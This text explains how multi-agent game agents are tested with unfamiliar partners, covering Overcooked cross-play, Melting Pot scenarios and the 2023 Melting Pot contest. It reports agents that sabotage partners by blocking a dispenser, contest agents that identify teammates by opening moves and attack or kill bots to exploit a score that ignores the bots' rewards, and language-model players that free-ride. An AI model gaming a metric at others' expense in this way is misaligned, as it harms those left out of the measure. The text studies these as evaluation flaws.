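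Imitation models play worst when the game is hardest. In Carroll and colleagues' study, the imitators played about as well as an average person on three layouts but much worse on Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. They also sometimes got stuck, so the researchers made them take a random action after three steps in the same position. If an agent scores low with such a partner, the reason may be only that the partner played badly.

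Since these sources have different weaknesses, testers often combine them. For example, *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) uses trained partners of varying skill and style as well as imitation models.

### When every partner follows the same convention

A large pool of partners is little use if they all have the same habits. In this invented example, agents P1, P2 and P3 always walk clockwise around the kitchen, Q always walks counterclockwise, and F is slower but gives way to anyone. Each cell gives the team's score.

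| | P1 | P2 | P3 | Q | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **P1** | 200 | 190 | 190 | 10 | 150 |
| **P2** | 190 | 200 | 190 | 10 | 150 |
| **P3** | 190 | 190 | 200 | 10 | 150 |
| **Q** | 10 | 10 | 10 | 200 | 150 |
| **F** | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 160 |

Suppose a tester wants to compare P1 with F, and the pool contains only P2 and P3. P1 averages 190 and F averages 150, so P1 looks like the better partner for strangers. If the tester adds Q, P1's average falls to (190 + 190 + 10)/3 = 130, while F still averages 150.

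The full table has a block of high scores where the P agents meet each other and a block of very low scores where they meet Q. A tester who sees this pattern should report the average for each block, because the overall average depends on how many partners in the pool follow each convention. With ten clockwise partners and one Q, P1 would average about 174 and beat F again. That would be the right result if ten in eleven of the intended partners walk clockwise.

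In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained self-play agents on Forced Coordination with two different strengths of reward for varied moves. Agents tended to work well with others trained under the same setting, but the two groups were completely incompatible. In Yokai, however, Wolski and colleagues found that different versions of one method made almost no difference, so a tester can't assume either result in a new game.

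Lauffer and colleagues also looked for a partner that would expose a self-play agent's weaknesses in Cramped Room. This partner had to be rational, meaning that its behaviour was the best reply to at least one possible teammate. The self-play agent scored 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with the new partner, because it moved clockwise to pass the other cook while the new partner moved counterclockwise, and they blocked each other. The nearly perfect cross-play scores for this layout in *OvercookedV2* may therefore be due to every agent in the pool passing on the same side.

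The two roles in a game can also require different skills. In Forced Coordination, one cook passes onions and the other collects them, and some agents could adapt to strangers in only one of these roles. The tester should therefore run each pairing in both role assignments.

### Checking that the partners differ

Low cross-play scores can come from sabotage as well as from different conventions. Some methods create varied partners by rewarding them for playing well with their own teammates and badly with everyone else. In Cramped Room, Lauffer and colleagues found that agents from one such method scored 240 in self-play but 1.25 in cross-play, because they stood in front of the dish dispenser so that their partner couldn't finish a soup. When the researchers also required the agents to be rational, they scored 240 in both tests. A tester should watch some of the worst games before concluding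 that two partners have incompatible styles.

Another check is to put all the partners in the same situations and compare their choices. Zhang and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

D = H(average of the partners' action probabilities) − average of H(each partner's action probabilities)

H is entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. Suppose one partner always turns left at a corner and another always turns right. Their average is 50% left and 50% right, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each partner's own entropy is 0, so D = 1. If both partners instead toss a coin, their average and each partner's own behavior all have an entropy of 1 bit. D is then 0, because the partners behave the same way even though their moves vary.

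A pool's average divergence can hide near-duplicates, so Zhang and colleagues also report the divergence between its two most similar partners. On Forced Coordination, one pool of eight partners had an average divergence of 0.200, but its two most similar partners differed by only 0.005, so the pool effectively had seven partners.

Partners may also choose different actions and still need the same help. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, therefore select partners by the teammates they require:

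1. They train many candidate partners. Each receives the game's normal points plus its own bonuses or penalties for certain events, which might include picking up a dish or putting an onion in a pot.
2. For each candidate, they train a best response, meaning a teammate that scores as highly as possible with that partner.
3. They count how often each event occurs when the best response plays.
4. They choose a set of partners whose best responses have very different counts, then add earlier checkpoints to include weaker players.

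Step 4 measures variety as the determinant of a table of similarities between best responses. With two partners, and the counts scaled so that each best response has a similarity of 1 with itself, the determinant is 1 − s², where s is the similarity between the two best responses. The determinant is 1 if they have nothing in common and 0 if they are identical. With more partners, it is still 0 if any two best responses are identical.

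Wang and colleagues also use the best responses for scoring, dividing the agent's score with each partner by the best response's score with the same partner. Suppose an agent gets 54 points with a weak partner, where the best response gets 60, and 120 with a strong partner, where the best response gets 240. Its raw score is higher with the strong partner, but its ratio is 0.5, compared with 0.9 for the weak one. By this measure, the methods they tested did worse with expert partners than with moderately skilled ones.

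The designer still has to decide which events partners might care about. If nobody lists "leaves dishes on the counter" as an event, the procedure won't deliberately create a partner who likes doing it.

### Holding partners out

Partners from a separate file may still be similar to those used in training. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates the two groups more strictly. Its agents learned from games with 80 teammates trained by reinforcement learning and were then tested with scripted teammates from four families, with five versions of each. The researchers checked that the scripted teammates typically chose different actions from the trained ones in more than half of the situations.

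The benchmark uses OvercookedV2 to test three methods of in-context learning, in which a network adapts by reading a record of recent play, without changing its weights. Algorithm Distillation learns from records of other agents improving with practice. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer learns to predict an expert's actions from examples of earlier play. AMAGO-Offline learns from the same data but tries to maximise the score directly. Each agent had 100 episodes with a teammate whose policy never changed, so it had plenty of time to learn that teammate's habits.

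| Average score with scripted teammates | Algorithm Distillation | Decision-Pretrained Transformer | AMAGO-Offline | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar layouts | 8.1 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| New layouts | 2.6 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 8.0 |

The trained agents did about as well as an agent moving at random on familiar layouts and worse on new ones. Their scores barely rose over the 100 episodes. Longer records, larger networks and information about the teammate's actions did not solve the problem.

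However, many of these pairings could hardly have separated good agents from bad ones. On four of the six familiar layouts, the most capable family of bots scored 40 points with both of the main methods and 35 to 40 with a partner that moved at random, so the bots were earning nearly all the points themselves. The two least capable families scored 0 there with both methods. A best-response score for each bot would show how much a good teammate could have added.

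The other two familiar layouts are more informative, but their results differ. On one, Algorithm Distillation scored −7.9 and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer −15.9, both worse than random moves, which scored 0. On the other, they scored 5.5 and 9.1, both better than random moves, which scored 0.2.

Jing and colleagues state that their conclusion is limited because they tested a single domain, a finite set of teammates, and only two players with fixed partners. They call it an open question whether the same failures would occur in games such as Hanabi or Melting Pot. Adding more teammates to the benchmark's 100 couldn't answer that question.

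*CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results for a related method. Its agent, also called CooT, adapted to unseen partners within a few episodes of the original Overcooked and outscored several alternatives. The test was easier because the held-out partners came from the same generated pool as the training partners. But that can't fully explain the better results, because Jing and colleagues also tried held-out teammates of the same trained kind and still saw little improvement during play. The two studies also used different versions of the game and different training data.

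### Comparing the pool with people

A pool of artificial partners is most useful if it ranks agents in the same order as people would. ZSC-Eval checked this for self-play and four methods that train agents with varied partners. These are the rankings on Counter Circuit, with 1 as the best. The last column gives the rank correlation with the human results, which is 1 if the order is identical.

| Test partners | HSP | FCP | MEP | COLE | Self-play | Agreement with people |
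|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | |
| ZSC-Eval's partners | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Imitation model | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.60 |
| Self-play agents | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0.10 |

COLE ranked first with the pool of self-play agents but fourth with people. This is good evidence against relying on self-play agents as the only test partners, but weaker evidence that ZSC-Eval's partners are better than an imitation model. The self-play method ranked last with every pool, and a random ordering of the other four methods would match the human ranking 1 time in 24. On Coordination Ring, ZSC-Eval's partners and the imitation model both had a correlation of 0.90.

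Carroll and colleagues tested each agent with about 20 people, and each person met only one agent, so an agent could score higher just because it got better players. In some later studies, each participant plays with several agents, which gives every agent more games and makes the comparison fairer. Zhang and colleagues recruited 73 people, who each played a 200-step game with each of six agents in random order. The tests used the Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit layouts. Their new agent, which had trained with varied partners on many other layouts, scored significantly higher than the other five, and participants rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. It had also come first when tested with imitation models, so in this case the cheaper test had the same winner.

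The random order matters because people improve with practice. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) also randomised the order for its 40 participants, who played six rounds each. It drew each agent from one of five training runs, so a single lucky run couldn't determine the result.

Scores with human partners and scores with artificial partners aren't interchangeable, even when they rank agents in the same order. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), agents generally scored lower with 40 human participants than with other AI agents, which the paper attributes to the participants' varying experience with the game. The paper also counts collisions per delivery, which is useful because a team can deliver many soups while the person constantly has to step aside. *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) examines how much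 teammates depend on each other, which would help identify teams in which one player does all the cooking.

The biggest difference between people and the partners in most test pools is that people adapt to the agent while it is adapting to them. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a version of Overcooked in which two players must settle on one of three salads without talking. If one player starts with tomato and the other with lettuce, and both switch to match their partner, they fail again and could keep swapping indefinitely. A partner with a fixed preference can't cause this problem, because the agent only has to copy that partner's choice.

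Biswas and colleagues first trained partners that adapt to a range of fixed players, then trained their agent with those adaptive partners. The agent learned when to wait and when to take the initiative. In a study with 25 people, it completed the task more often than agents from competing methods. A tester can build adaptive partners the same way and keep some for the final test. If all the test partners are fixed, an agent that always gives way could get a perfect score and then get stuck in its first game with a considerate person, because each would keep giving way to the other.

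## Testing across many games: Melting Pot

Testing an agent with a varied pool of kitchen partners still covers only one game. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) wanted to test agents in many games, but building a new test game is about as much work as making a new computer game. They saved much of this work by reusing each game with different players. An agent that has learned to share a kitchen with one cook faces a new problem when a different cook takes over, even in the same kitchen. They made about 85 tests from 21 games this way.

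In Melting Pot, a substrate is a game's map, rules and rewards, without any players. The agents being tested are the focal agents. The other players, called the background population, are bots that the designers trained in advance. A scenario combines a substrate with a particular background population and serves as one test item.

The games have between two and sixteen players and range from pure conflict to pure common interest, with many mixed-motive games in between. Agents see a small part of the map as coloured pixels and have to discover the rules by trial and error.

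### From training to a score

The test works as follows:

1. A research team lets its learning method practise on a substrate for as long as it likes. The method produces a group of trained agents, typically one for each seat in the game.
2. The tester reserves some seats for focal agents and fills the rest with bots that the agents have never met.
3. For each focal seat, the tester draws one of the trained agents at random. The same agent can fill several seats.
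4. The players play many episodes, with no further training.
5. The tester averages the focal agents' rewards.

Leibo and colleagues call this a zero-shot test because the agents can't train with the bots. But an episode usually lasts 1,000 steps and the agents have memory, so they can watch the bots and respond. That makes the test closer to ad hoc teamwork than to two drivers guessing which side of the road to take.

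The score is the focal per-capita return:

R̄ = (1/m) × Σ E[Rᵢ]

Here m is the number of focal agents, the sum runs over those agents only, and E[Rᵢ] is agent i's expected total reward in an episode. Suppose four focal agents collect 30, 20, 10 and 0 apples, while three bots collect 50, 40 and 40. The score is (30 + 20 + 10 + 0)/4 = 15. If the focal agents instead drove the bots away and collected 16 apples each, their score would rise to 16, even though the total for all seven players would fall from 190 apples to 64.

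The players' total reward would reflect this loss, but it can't serve as the main score for the whole suite. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) point out in *Melting Pot 2.0* that this total is always zero in the purely competitive games. Both papers suggest also reporting the bots' average reward and how evenly it is divided among them, since harm to the bots may warn of harm to people.

The random draw in step 3 penalises groups that rely on a fixed division of labour. Suppose seven agents train together, and two learn only to clean a river while five learn only to pick apples. If the tester draws four agents, the chance of getting no cleaner is (5/7)⁴, or about 26%. A group that worked perfectly in training would fail about a quarter of its tests. The designers intended this because they wanted agents that can take on whatever job is missing.

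### Residents, visitors and copies

Leibo and colleagues explain their scenarios with the example of a self-driving car company. The company doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority, so it has to test both. The focal agents are outnumbered by bots in visitor mode and outnumber them in resident mode. In universalisation mode, every player is a copy of the same agent, which shows what would happen if everyone behaved like that agent.

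The game Clean Up shows how much these modes can differ. Seven players earn a point for each apple they pick. Apples grow more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier, and stop growing once it is too dirty. A player has to leave the orchard to clean the river, so each would rather pick apples while somebody else cleans. These are some of the 2021 scenarios:

| Scenario | Focal agents | Bots | A good response |
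|---|---|---|---|
| Visiting altruists | 3 | 4 that nearly always clean | Pick apples |
| Visiting turn-takers | 3 | 4 that switch between cleaning and eating every 250 steps | Clean while the bots eat |
| Hosting free riders | 4 | 3 that never clean | Keep cleaning anyway |
| Hosting a reciprocator | 6 | 1 that cleans if anyone else does | Always have someone cleaning |
| Hosting suspicious reciprocators | 5 | 2 that clean if at least two others do | Start with two cleaners, then let one stop |
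| Universalisation | 7 copies | none | Share out the cleaning and eating |

An agent that never cleans would do very well with the altruists and get almost nothing in the universalisation test. An agent that punishes anyone who doesn't clean would do badly with turn-takers that begin by eating, because it would mistake them for free riders. A single scenario can therefore favour selfish or harsh behaviour, so a tester has to look at an agent's results across all of them.

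The universalisation test needs no bots, so a research team could easily train for it. Leibo and colleagues include it to help diagnose failures, not to test how agents handle unfamiliar players.

### How the designers make the bots

The designers decide what a bot should do, then reward it for game events that the focal agents get no direct reward for, such as cleaning a patch of river. This makes the bot's task much easier than the focal agents' task of working out a good strategy from pixels and their own score.

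Some behaviour, such as cleaning only if others clean, is too complicated to train with a single reward. The designers instead train one network to follow several simple goals, then write a short program that switches between them. They call such a bot a puppet.

Bots also have to cope with the agents they will meet in the test, so the designers train them alongside other bots, including some that learn from the game's normal rewards, as the focal agents do. Finally, the designers test candidates in 10 to 30 episodes with a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar bots and reject any that don't behave as intended.

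Commons Harvest: Partnership required bots with a skill that nobody knew how to train. In this game, two players have to guard the two entrances to a room of apples, and each has to trust the other not to strip the trees. The designers drew an invisible line down the middle of the room and penalised the bots for crossing it, so each bot learned to guard one entrance and pick apples only on its own side. This behaviour doesn't involve trust, but it lets the bots work with an agent that does trust its partner.

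These methods produce many varied partners with little effort, but the checks show only that a bot behaves as its designer intended, not that it behaves like a person. Most of the 2021 bots learned with A3C, one of the algorithms under test, so some of them may have been more familiar to A3C agents than to other agents.

### The first results

Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms in 2021. A3C and V-MPO are general-purpose methods, while OPRE was designed for games with several players and learns a set of strategic responses to other players. For each algorithm, they trained one group of agents per substrate, and each agent practised for a billion steps. In all but the purely competitive games, they also trained versions of each algorithm in which the players shared their rewards.

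A score of 20 points may be excellent in one game and terrible in another, so Melting Pot uses reference points. The low one is an agent that moves at random, and the high one comes from "exploiters", agents that train directly on the test scenario. Melting Pot then rescales the results so that the worst agent in each scenario gets 0 and the best gets 1.

These are some of OPRE's results before rescaling. Scores are comparable only within a row, because different bots create different opportunities.

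| Game | Other players | Own reward | Shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | Training partners | 29.5 | 41.6 |
| Stag Hunt | Bots that hunt stag | 34.1 | 16.4 |
| Stag Hunt | Bots that hunt hare | 26.4 | 2.4 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Training partners | 7.1 | 22.8 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Bots that always cooperate | 28.2 | 5.5 |
| Clean Up | Training partners | 0.0 | 72.8 |
| Clean Up | Altruists | 330.6 | 290.7 |
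| Clean Up | Free riders | 0.0 | 18.7 |
| Clean Up | Copies of itself | 0.0 | 16.7 |

In Stag Hunt, two players who both choose stag get 4 points each. Choosing hare always earns 2, and choosing stag alone earns nothing. Agents that shared rewards did better than the others in training but much worse with the bots. According to the paper, these agents had only learned to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them.

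That fits their score of 2.4 with the hare hunters, but it doesn't explain why they also did badly with bots that hunt stag. Another rule may be part of the reason. After each encounter, the player with the lower reward leaves the game for 200 steps, and a tie counts as a win for whoever started the encounter. Agents that share all their rewards have little reason to care which of them starts, so they may have learned to be slow to start encounters. Some of the gap could then be due to speed rather than cooperation.

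In the Prisoner's Dilemma scenario where one focal agent visits seven bots that always cooperate, the designers' stated objective is to exploit them. A high score there is therefore no evidence that an agent is cooperative in the ordinary sense. The same is true of a high score in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma. Melting Pot measures how well agents do among others, which only sometimes requires cooperation.

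In Clean Up, agents trained on their own rewards never learned to keep the river clean, so they scored nothing with their training partners. They still averaged 330.6 with the altruists, who cleaned the river for them. Only agents that shared rewards made real progress. Even they seem to have relied on particular players to clean, because V-MPO's reward-sharing agents scored 188.6 with their training partners but 13.5 when every player was a copy of the same agent.

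A similar problem appeared in a chemistry game. OPRE agents averaged 237.9 with their training partners and between 139 and 178 with the bots, but only 1.5 with copies of themselves, apparently because each agent had learned only one part of the job.

Selfish training could be worse than no training. In Commons Harvest: Open, apples grow back only if other apples are nearby, so a patch that players strip never recovers. Agents trained on their own rewards collected about 16 apples each with their training partners, while agents that moved at random collected 30.

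No algorithm learned the two cooking games, and every trained group scored 0 when playing by itself. An A3C agent that joined three competent bots in a divided kitchen averaged 211.7, but the bots did nearly all the cooking, because an agent moving at random in its place averaged 198.6. The A3C agent still got 0.60 on the rescaled measure, which runs from 0 for the worst agent to 1 for the exploiter. The worst agent got in the way and averaged 125.0, while the exploiter averaged 268.9. The random agent would have got 0.51.

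V-MPO ranked first overall, followed by OPRE and A3C. Each algorithm had only one training run on each substrate, so luck could have affected the result in any particular game.

### What version 2.0 changed

Melting Pot 2.0 has more than 50 substrates and over 250 scenarios. It also fully supports asymmetric games, where players have different roles. The tester now fills each position with an agent trained for its role, so a group can divide some of the work in advance without failing the test.

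Roles make it easier to test situations in which players benefit from agreeing but prefer different outcomes. In Allelopathic Harvest, for example, some of the sixteen players earn 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other colour, while others earn 2 for green and 1 for any other colour. Berries ripen at a rate proportional to the share of plants that are their colour, so with an even mix of three colours they ripen a third as fast as they would if every plant were green.

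A player who prefers red averages (2 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1.33 points per berry from the even mix and 1 point from an all-green map. But the green map produces three times as many berries, so if everyone gets an equal share, the player earns 3 points there for every 1.33 from the even mix. In one scenario, four agents that prefer red join twelve bots that plant green. The sensible response is to accept green, because an agent that insists on red would lower everyone's score, including its own.

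Agapiou and colleagues also repeated the baseline experiments, with three training runs per substrate. This time A3C, which they renamed ACB, came first and OPRE came last. They think the ranking changed mainly because of a component that adjusts for differences in reward size between games. In 2021 V-MPO had this component and the other two didn't. The original ranking may therefore have depended more on this component than on how well each algorithm handles other players. Agapiou and colleagues warn readers not to treat either set of results as a definitive ranking.

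Agapiou and colleagues also have a convincing explanation for the cooking failures. Most other researchers reward agents for intermediate steps during training. Agapiou and colleagues didn't, to keep the method consistent across the suite, so agents had to complete a whole recipe by chance before they learned anything. The low scores are therefore evidence about exploration, but little evidence about whether the agents could have coordinated with a stranger once they knew how to cook. Research teams can turn on an extra reward for using the cooking pot during training, as long as they turn it off for the test.

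The reference points also failed sometimes. In 16 scenarios the exploiters did no better than random, and the designers trained effective replacements for only five of them. In the game Coins, the problem was the random agent. A player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but the other player loses 2 points if the coin is their colour. Two players who grab every coin average about 0. A random agent collects few coins and loses many points, so it scores far below 0. If, for example, the random agent scored −100, the grabbers 0 and the best agent 20, the grabbers' rescaled score would be (0 + 100)/(20 + 100) = 0.83. In the real experiment, every algorithm looked successful in Coins although none had learned to cooperate.

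### New partners, but not new games

A research team that runs the full suite trains a separate group of agents for every substrate, so an agent trained on Clean Up never plays Stag Hunt. Leibo and colleagues note that policies can't move between substrates because what agents see and which actions they can take may differ.

A high average across the suite therefore supports the claim that a learning method produces agents that do well with new partners. It doesn't show how any one agent would do in a new game. Adding another 50 substrates wouldn't change this, because agents would be trained on those too.

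Melting Pot keeps the environment familiar by design, to isolate how agents respond to new players. Other research on generalisation in reinforcement learning mostly changes the physical environment, such as the layout of a level. If the game and the players both changed, an agent might fail because it couldn't find the river, and the tester could mistake the failure for selfishness.

The separation isn't perfect, because new players can take a familiar game into situations that never came up in training. *OvercookedV2* found that such situations caused many apparent failures of coordination. Leibo and colleagues similarly acknowledge that agents will do well only if their training explored behaviour like that of the bots.

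Melting Pot also has fewer distinct games than substrates. In version 2.0, 15 substrates share one mechanism, in which players collect items that determine their choice in a simple payoff table. These 15 still differ in their incentives, which matter more for a claim about cooperation than how players move around. Another seven substrates are kitchens, which are closer to duplicates because players have the same common interest in all of them.

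*Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) trains agents on five Melting Pot games and tests them on a sixth. This departs from the original protocol, which does not test the broader claim that agents can generalize to new games.

### Faster versions and language-model players

Training on Melting Pot requires over 1,000 processors or a great deal of time, according to Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) in *SocialJax*. They rebuilt nine environments, mostly from version 2.0, to run on graphics chips. A billion steps of Coins then took about three hours, compared with about 150 or 1,300 hours for the original, depending on the training software. This speed makes it much more practical to repeat training runs, which the first Melting Pot experiments did not do.

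SocialJax also tested shared rewards in Clean Up, where agents trained on their own rewards again got nothing. Agents that valued another player's apple as much as their own had an average return of 970, while agents that valued it half as much as their own averaged 1,780. The paper suggests that full sharing makes it hard for an agent to tell which of its actions helped. But these agents played with the partners they had trained with, so the result doesn't show how much sharing would work best with strangers.

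Language models can play these games without training on each one, if someone translates the game into text. Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues made an early attempt in *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?* (2024). They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now long out of date. The models struggled to read a map drawn in symbols, so the researchers gave them a list of objects with coordinates. In Commons Harvest, the models showed some willingness to cooperate but little understanding of how to do it effectively.

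Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, tested one language-model agent on 30 scenarios in four Melting Pot games. The agent writes down guesses about each player's strategy, such as "always defects", and uses each guess to predict what that player will do next. Every guess has a value V, which changes after each prediction:

V ← V + 0.3 × (r − V)

Here r is 1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong. The agent relies on a guess once its value passes 0.7. A guess that starts at 0 rises to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76 with successive correct predictions, so it needs four to pass the threshold. A single mistake then lowers the value to 0.23, and the agent starts looking for a better explanation. This lets it respond quickly to a partner who changes strategy.

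The agent played all four games without training on any of them, and in three it outscored reinforcement-learning agents that had trained for a billion steps or more. However, the researchers wrote the code that described the map and carried out instructions such as walking to a particular spot, so the agent did not have to learn each game from pixels as the other agents did.

More recently, researchers have used language models to write programs that play these games. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote and revised a program for a ten-player version of Clean Up. The program's efficiency score was 0.45 without revision, 1.79 when the model was given only the reward from earlier attempts, and 2.75 when it was also given measures such as how equally the players had shared the apples. Programs written this way easily beat the paper's comparison methods that did not use language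 models.

*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) uses one program to control every player, which resembles Melting Pot's universalisation test. The players can divide the work efficiently because they all follow the same plan, but a tester learns nothing about how the program would cope with a player who doesn't.

### Changing the rules as well as the players

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) changed both in the same experiment. In its version of Clean Up, waste comes in several colours and shades, and players pick up two tools in a row to make a cleaning device. Seven of the 16 possible ordered pairs of tools work, each in a different way, which gives 16!/9! = 57,657,600 possible sets of rules. Players have to discover the rules by experiment over five rounds, with the same map and rules each time. They can't talk to each other, but they keep notes between rounds. A version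 of Commons Harvest hides which apples are worth most and which grow back fastest.

The researchers first tested eight language models in teams of five copies. Claude Opus 5.5 did best in both games. Most models improved after the first round of Clean Up as they learned the rules, but the cleaning then fell to fewer and fewer players. The paper measures this with the effective number of cleaners:

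1/(s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + s₄² + s₅²)

Each s is one player's share of the cleaning. If all five players do a fifth, the result is 5. If one does 60% and the others 10% each, it is 1/(0.36 + 4 × 0.01) = 2.5. The number fell over the five rounds for nearly every model. Some players wrote in their notes after a good round that they would leave the cleaning to others, which helps explain the drop. In Commons Harvest, every team eventually stripped the orchard, though the Claude team took much longer than the rest.

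The researchers then had five different models play together. In Clean Up, Claude kept cleaning while two of the other models almost stopped. The mixed team collected more apples than any same-model team except Claude's, but Claude's return was far lower than it had been with its copies. In Commons Harvest, Claude stopped leaving apples to regrow because the other models took them. Its return fell to their level, and the orchard died as early as it had with the other models' teams.

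From the teams of copies alone, a tester would have expected Claude to preserve the orchard for longer whoever it played with. In the mixed Clean Up game, Claude's own return did not show that it was doing much of the work for everyone else.

This comes closer than the original Melting Pot to testing agents in new games with new partners, but the sample is small. Each model team played only three sets of rules per game, and the test included only one combination of five models. The millions of possible rule sets also vary only two underlying dilemmas, so a model that understands why orchards die can use that knowledge in every version of Commons Harvest. The results are therefore better evidence about whether agents can discover unfamiliar rules than about whether they can cooperate in an unfamiliar kind of conflict.

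## Scoring a suite: the 2023 Melting Pot contest

A suite like Melting Pot produces a score for each scenario. People who want to compare agents usually want a single ranking, so somebody has to decide how to combine the scores. The organisers of a public contest in 2023 chose a rule for this and later concluded that it had rewarded some agents for behaving badly towards strangers.

### The design

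The Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement, *Cooperative AI Contest*, describes promoting social welfare as part of cooperative intelligence. But the organisers ranked entries by the focal per-capita return, which leaves out the bots' rewards.

More than 600 people took part. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*, describe the four substrates, for each of which a team had to submit agents:

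| Substrate | Players | Source of conflict | Public scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 7 | Everyone needs a clean river, but cleaners give up time for picking apples | 9 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 8 | Each player can gain by defecting | 6 |
| Territory | 9 | Players can share the land or take it from each other | 4 |
| Allelopathic Harvest | 16 | Players gain by growing one colour of berry but prefer different colours | 3 |

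The contest had three phases:

1. In the development phase, 73 teams tested their agents on 22 public scenarios and could inspect the bots in them.
2. For ten days, teams could get scores on 12 of the 51 held-out scenarios and revise their agents.
3. In the final, 23 teams each chose up to three of their entries. The organisers ran these on all 51 held-out scenarios, with 80 episodes per scenario, and counted each team's best entry.

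The teams had therefore already received feedback on nearly a quarter of the final scenarios, although they never saw the bots' code. The remaining 39 resembled the public scenarios because the organisers made them by varying features such as the number of focal agents.

The organisers ran 80 episodes per scenario, so luck had little influence on the final scores, and the leading teams' confidence intervals barely overlapped. But the intervals reflect only how precisely the organisers measured performance on these four substrates, and the same teams might have ranked differently on four others.

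The organisers rescaled each score using the baseline results that Agapiou and colleagues had published with Melting Pot 2.0:

normalised score = (entry's return − worst baseline) / (best baseline − worst baseline)

A normalised score of 1.0 matches the best baseline. Scores have no upper limit, so a game in which the baselines did about equally well can dominate the average. If the baselines scored 10 and 20 in one game and a new entry scores 34, its normalised score is (34 − 10)/(20 − 10) = 2.4. In a game where the baselines scored 0 and 100, the same 14-point lead over the best baseline gives only 1.14.

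Eight of the 23 teams averaged more than 1.0.

### How teams got high scores

The winning team, Marlshmallows, wrote a separate set of rules for each substrate instead of training its agents. It watched how the agents did and adjusted the rules.

In Clean Up, the team's agents first line up along a wall. At step 35, the two nearest the water become cleaners and the others become apple pickers. One cleaner leaves for the orchard if it has recently seen at least two other players in the water, while the other waits until it has seen three. Both go back to cleaning if they stop seeing apples. This divides the work sensibly and adjusts to how much the bots clean.

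The team's rules make its agents much less friendly in Territory, where players claim walls by firing a beam at them and can also attack each other. The agents begin with a fixed sequence of turns and shots, and treat any neighbour who doesn't perform it as an outsider. They then try to get within range of outsiders they can reach, while avoiding places where an outsider could hit them.

Trivedi and colleagues watched videos of the submitted agents and found the same kind of teamwork. In one Territory game, two focal agents killed the only bot and then shared the land. This counted as a success because the ranking rule left out the bot's return.

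The opening moves are a convention that agents can use to identify and attack players who don't share it. An entry could therefore do well in resident mode, where its agents are the majority, by having them cooperate with each other and attack strangers.

Another team, rookie, had a similar idea and combined reinforcement learning with hand-written strategies. Its Territory agents recognised each other by their first moves, then tried to take other players' land. In Allelopathic Harvest, the team's agents were supposed to identify themselves by turning blue, an unpopular colour. The team had mixed up the codes for red and blue, noticed only on the last day, and did poorly in that game.

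According to the announcement, agents would face settings in which they "must engage in cooperative behaviour" to get a high return. Trivedi and colleagues describe a weaker requirement, that an agent *can* achieve its goals while promoting social welfare. A scenario can meet this requirement even if an agent would do better by attacking than by cooperating.

High scorers often left the bots with low returns, and the problem was worst among hand-written entries. The top two teams also owed their places to high scores on a few substrates and did very badly on others.

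#### What the organisers would change

Trivedi and colleagues had assumed that agents trained by reinforcement learning wouldn't exploit the difference between focal agents and bots, and they hadn't planned for people writing rules that did. They concluded that ranking teams on each substrate separately would have stopped anyone from winning by excelling in only a few, and that the final scenarios should have differed more from the public ones. They also concluded that they should have used several measures of social welfare, because entrants had optimised the single measure at the bots' expense.

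A contest could better prevent teams from benefiting when their agents recognise each other by including more scenarios with a single focal agent, which has no teammates to recognise, or by filling some of the seats with other teams' agents. Banning hand-written rules would not be enough, since agents could also learn to recognise each other through training.

The organisers also checked their ranking with the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the results before averaging. The teams stayed in the same order, although their scores were closer together. This suggests that the ranking didn't depend on a few extreme results, but the check used the same focal returns, so it couldn't detect harm to the bots.

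### Which abilities produced the scores?

A team's total score doesn't show whether it was good at cooperating or at something else. In *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) developed the measurement layout to tell such explanations apart. This statistical model estimates several abilities at once by comparing an agent's performance on tasks with different demands. For example, if an agent does well among strangers except when they expect it to return favours, it is probably bad at reciprocity.

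The contest report includes a first analysis of this kind for eight entries. The entry with the highest total had the lowest estimated ability of the eight in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An entry from Team 11 was weak almost everywhere but had the highest estimated ability in Allelopathic Harvest.

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, then focused on prosocial abilities. For each of the 51 scenarios, the organisers had marked 16 possible demands as present or absent. Tešić and colleagues removed duplicate demands and kept only those that were associated with lower scores, since a real demand should make a scenario harder. Seven remained: welcoming newcomers, being a visitor, time pressure, following conventions, teaching, forgiveness and reciprocity.

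They fitted a separate model to each entry, using its average score over every five episodes, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The model has three steps:

λᵢⱼ = (1 − δᵢⱼ) × ρ + δᵢⱼ × θⱼ

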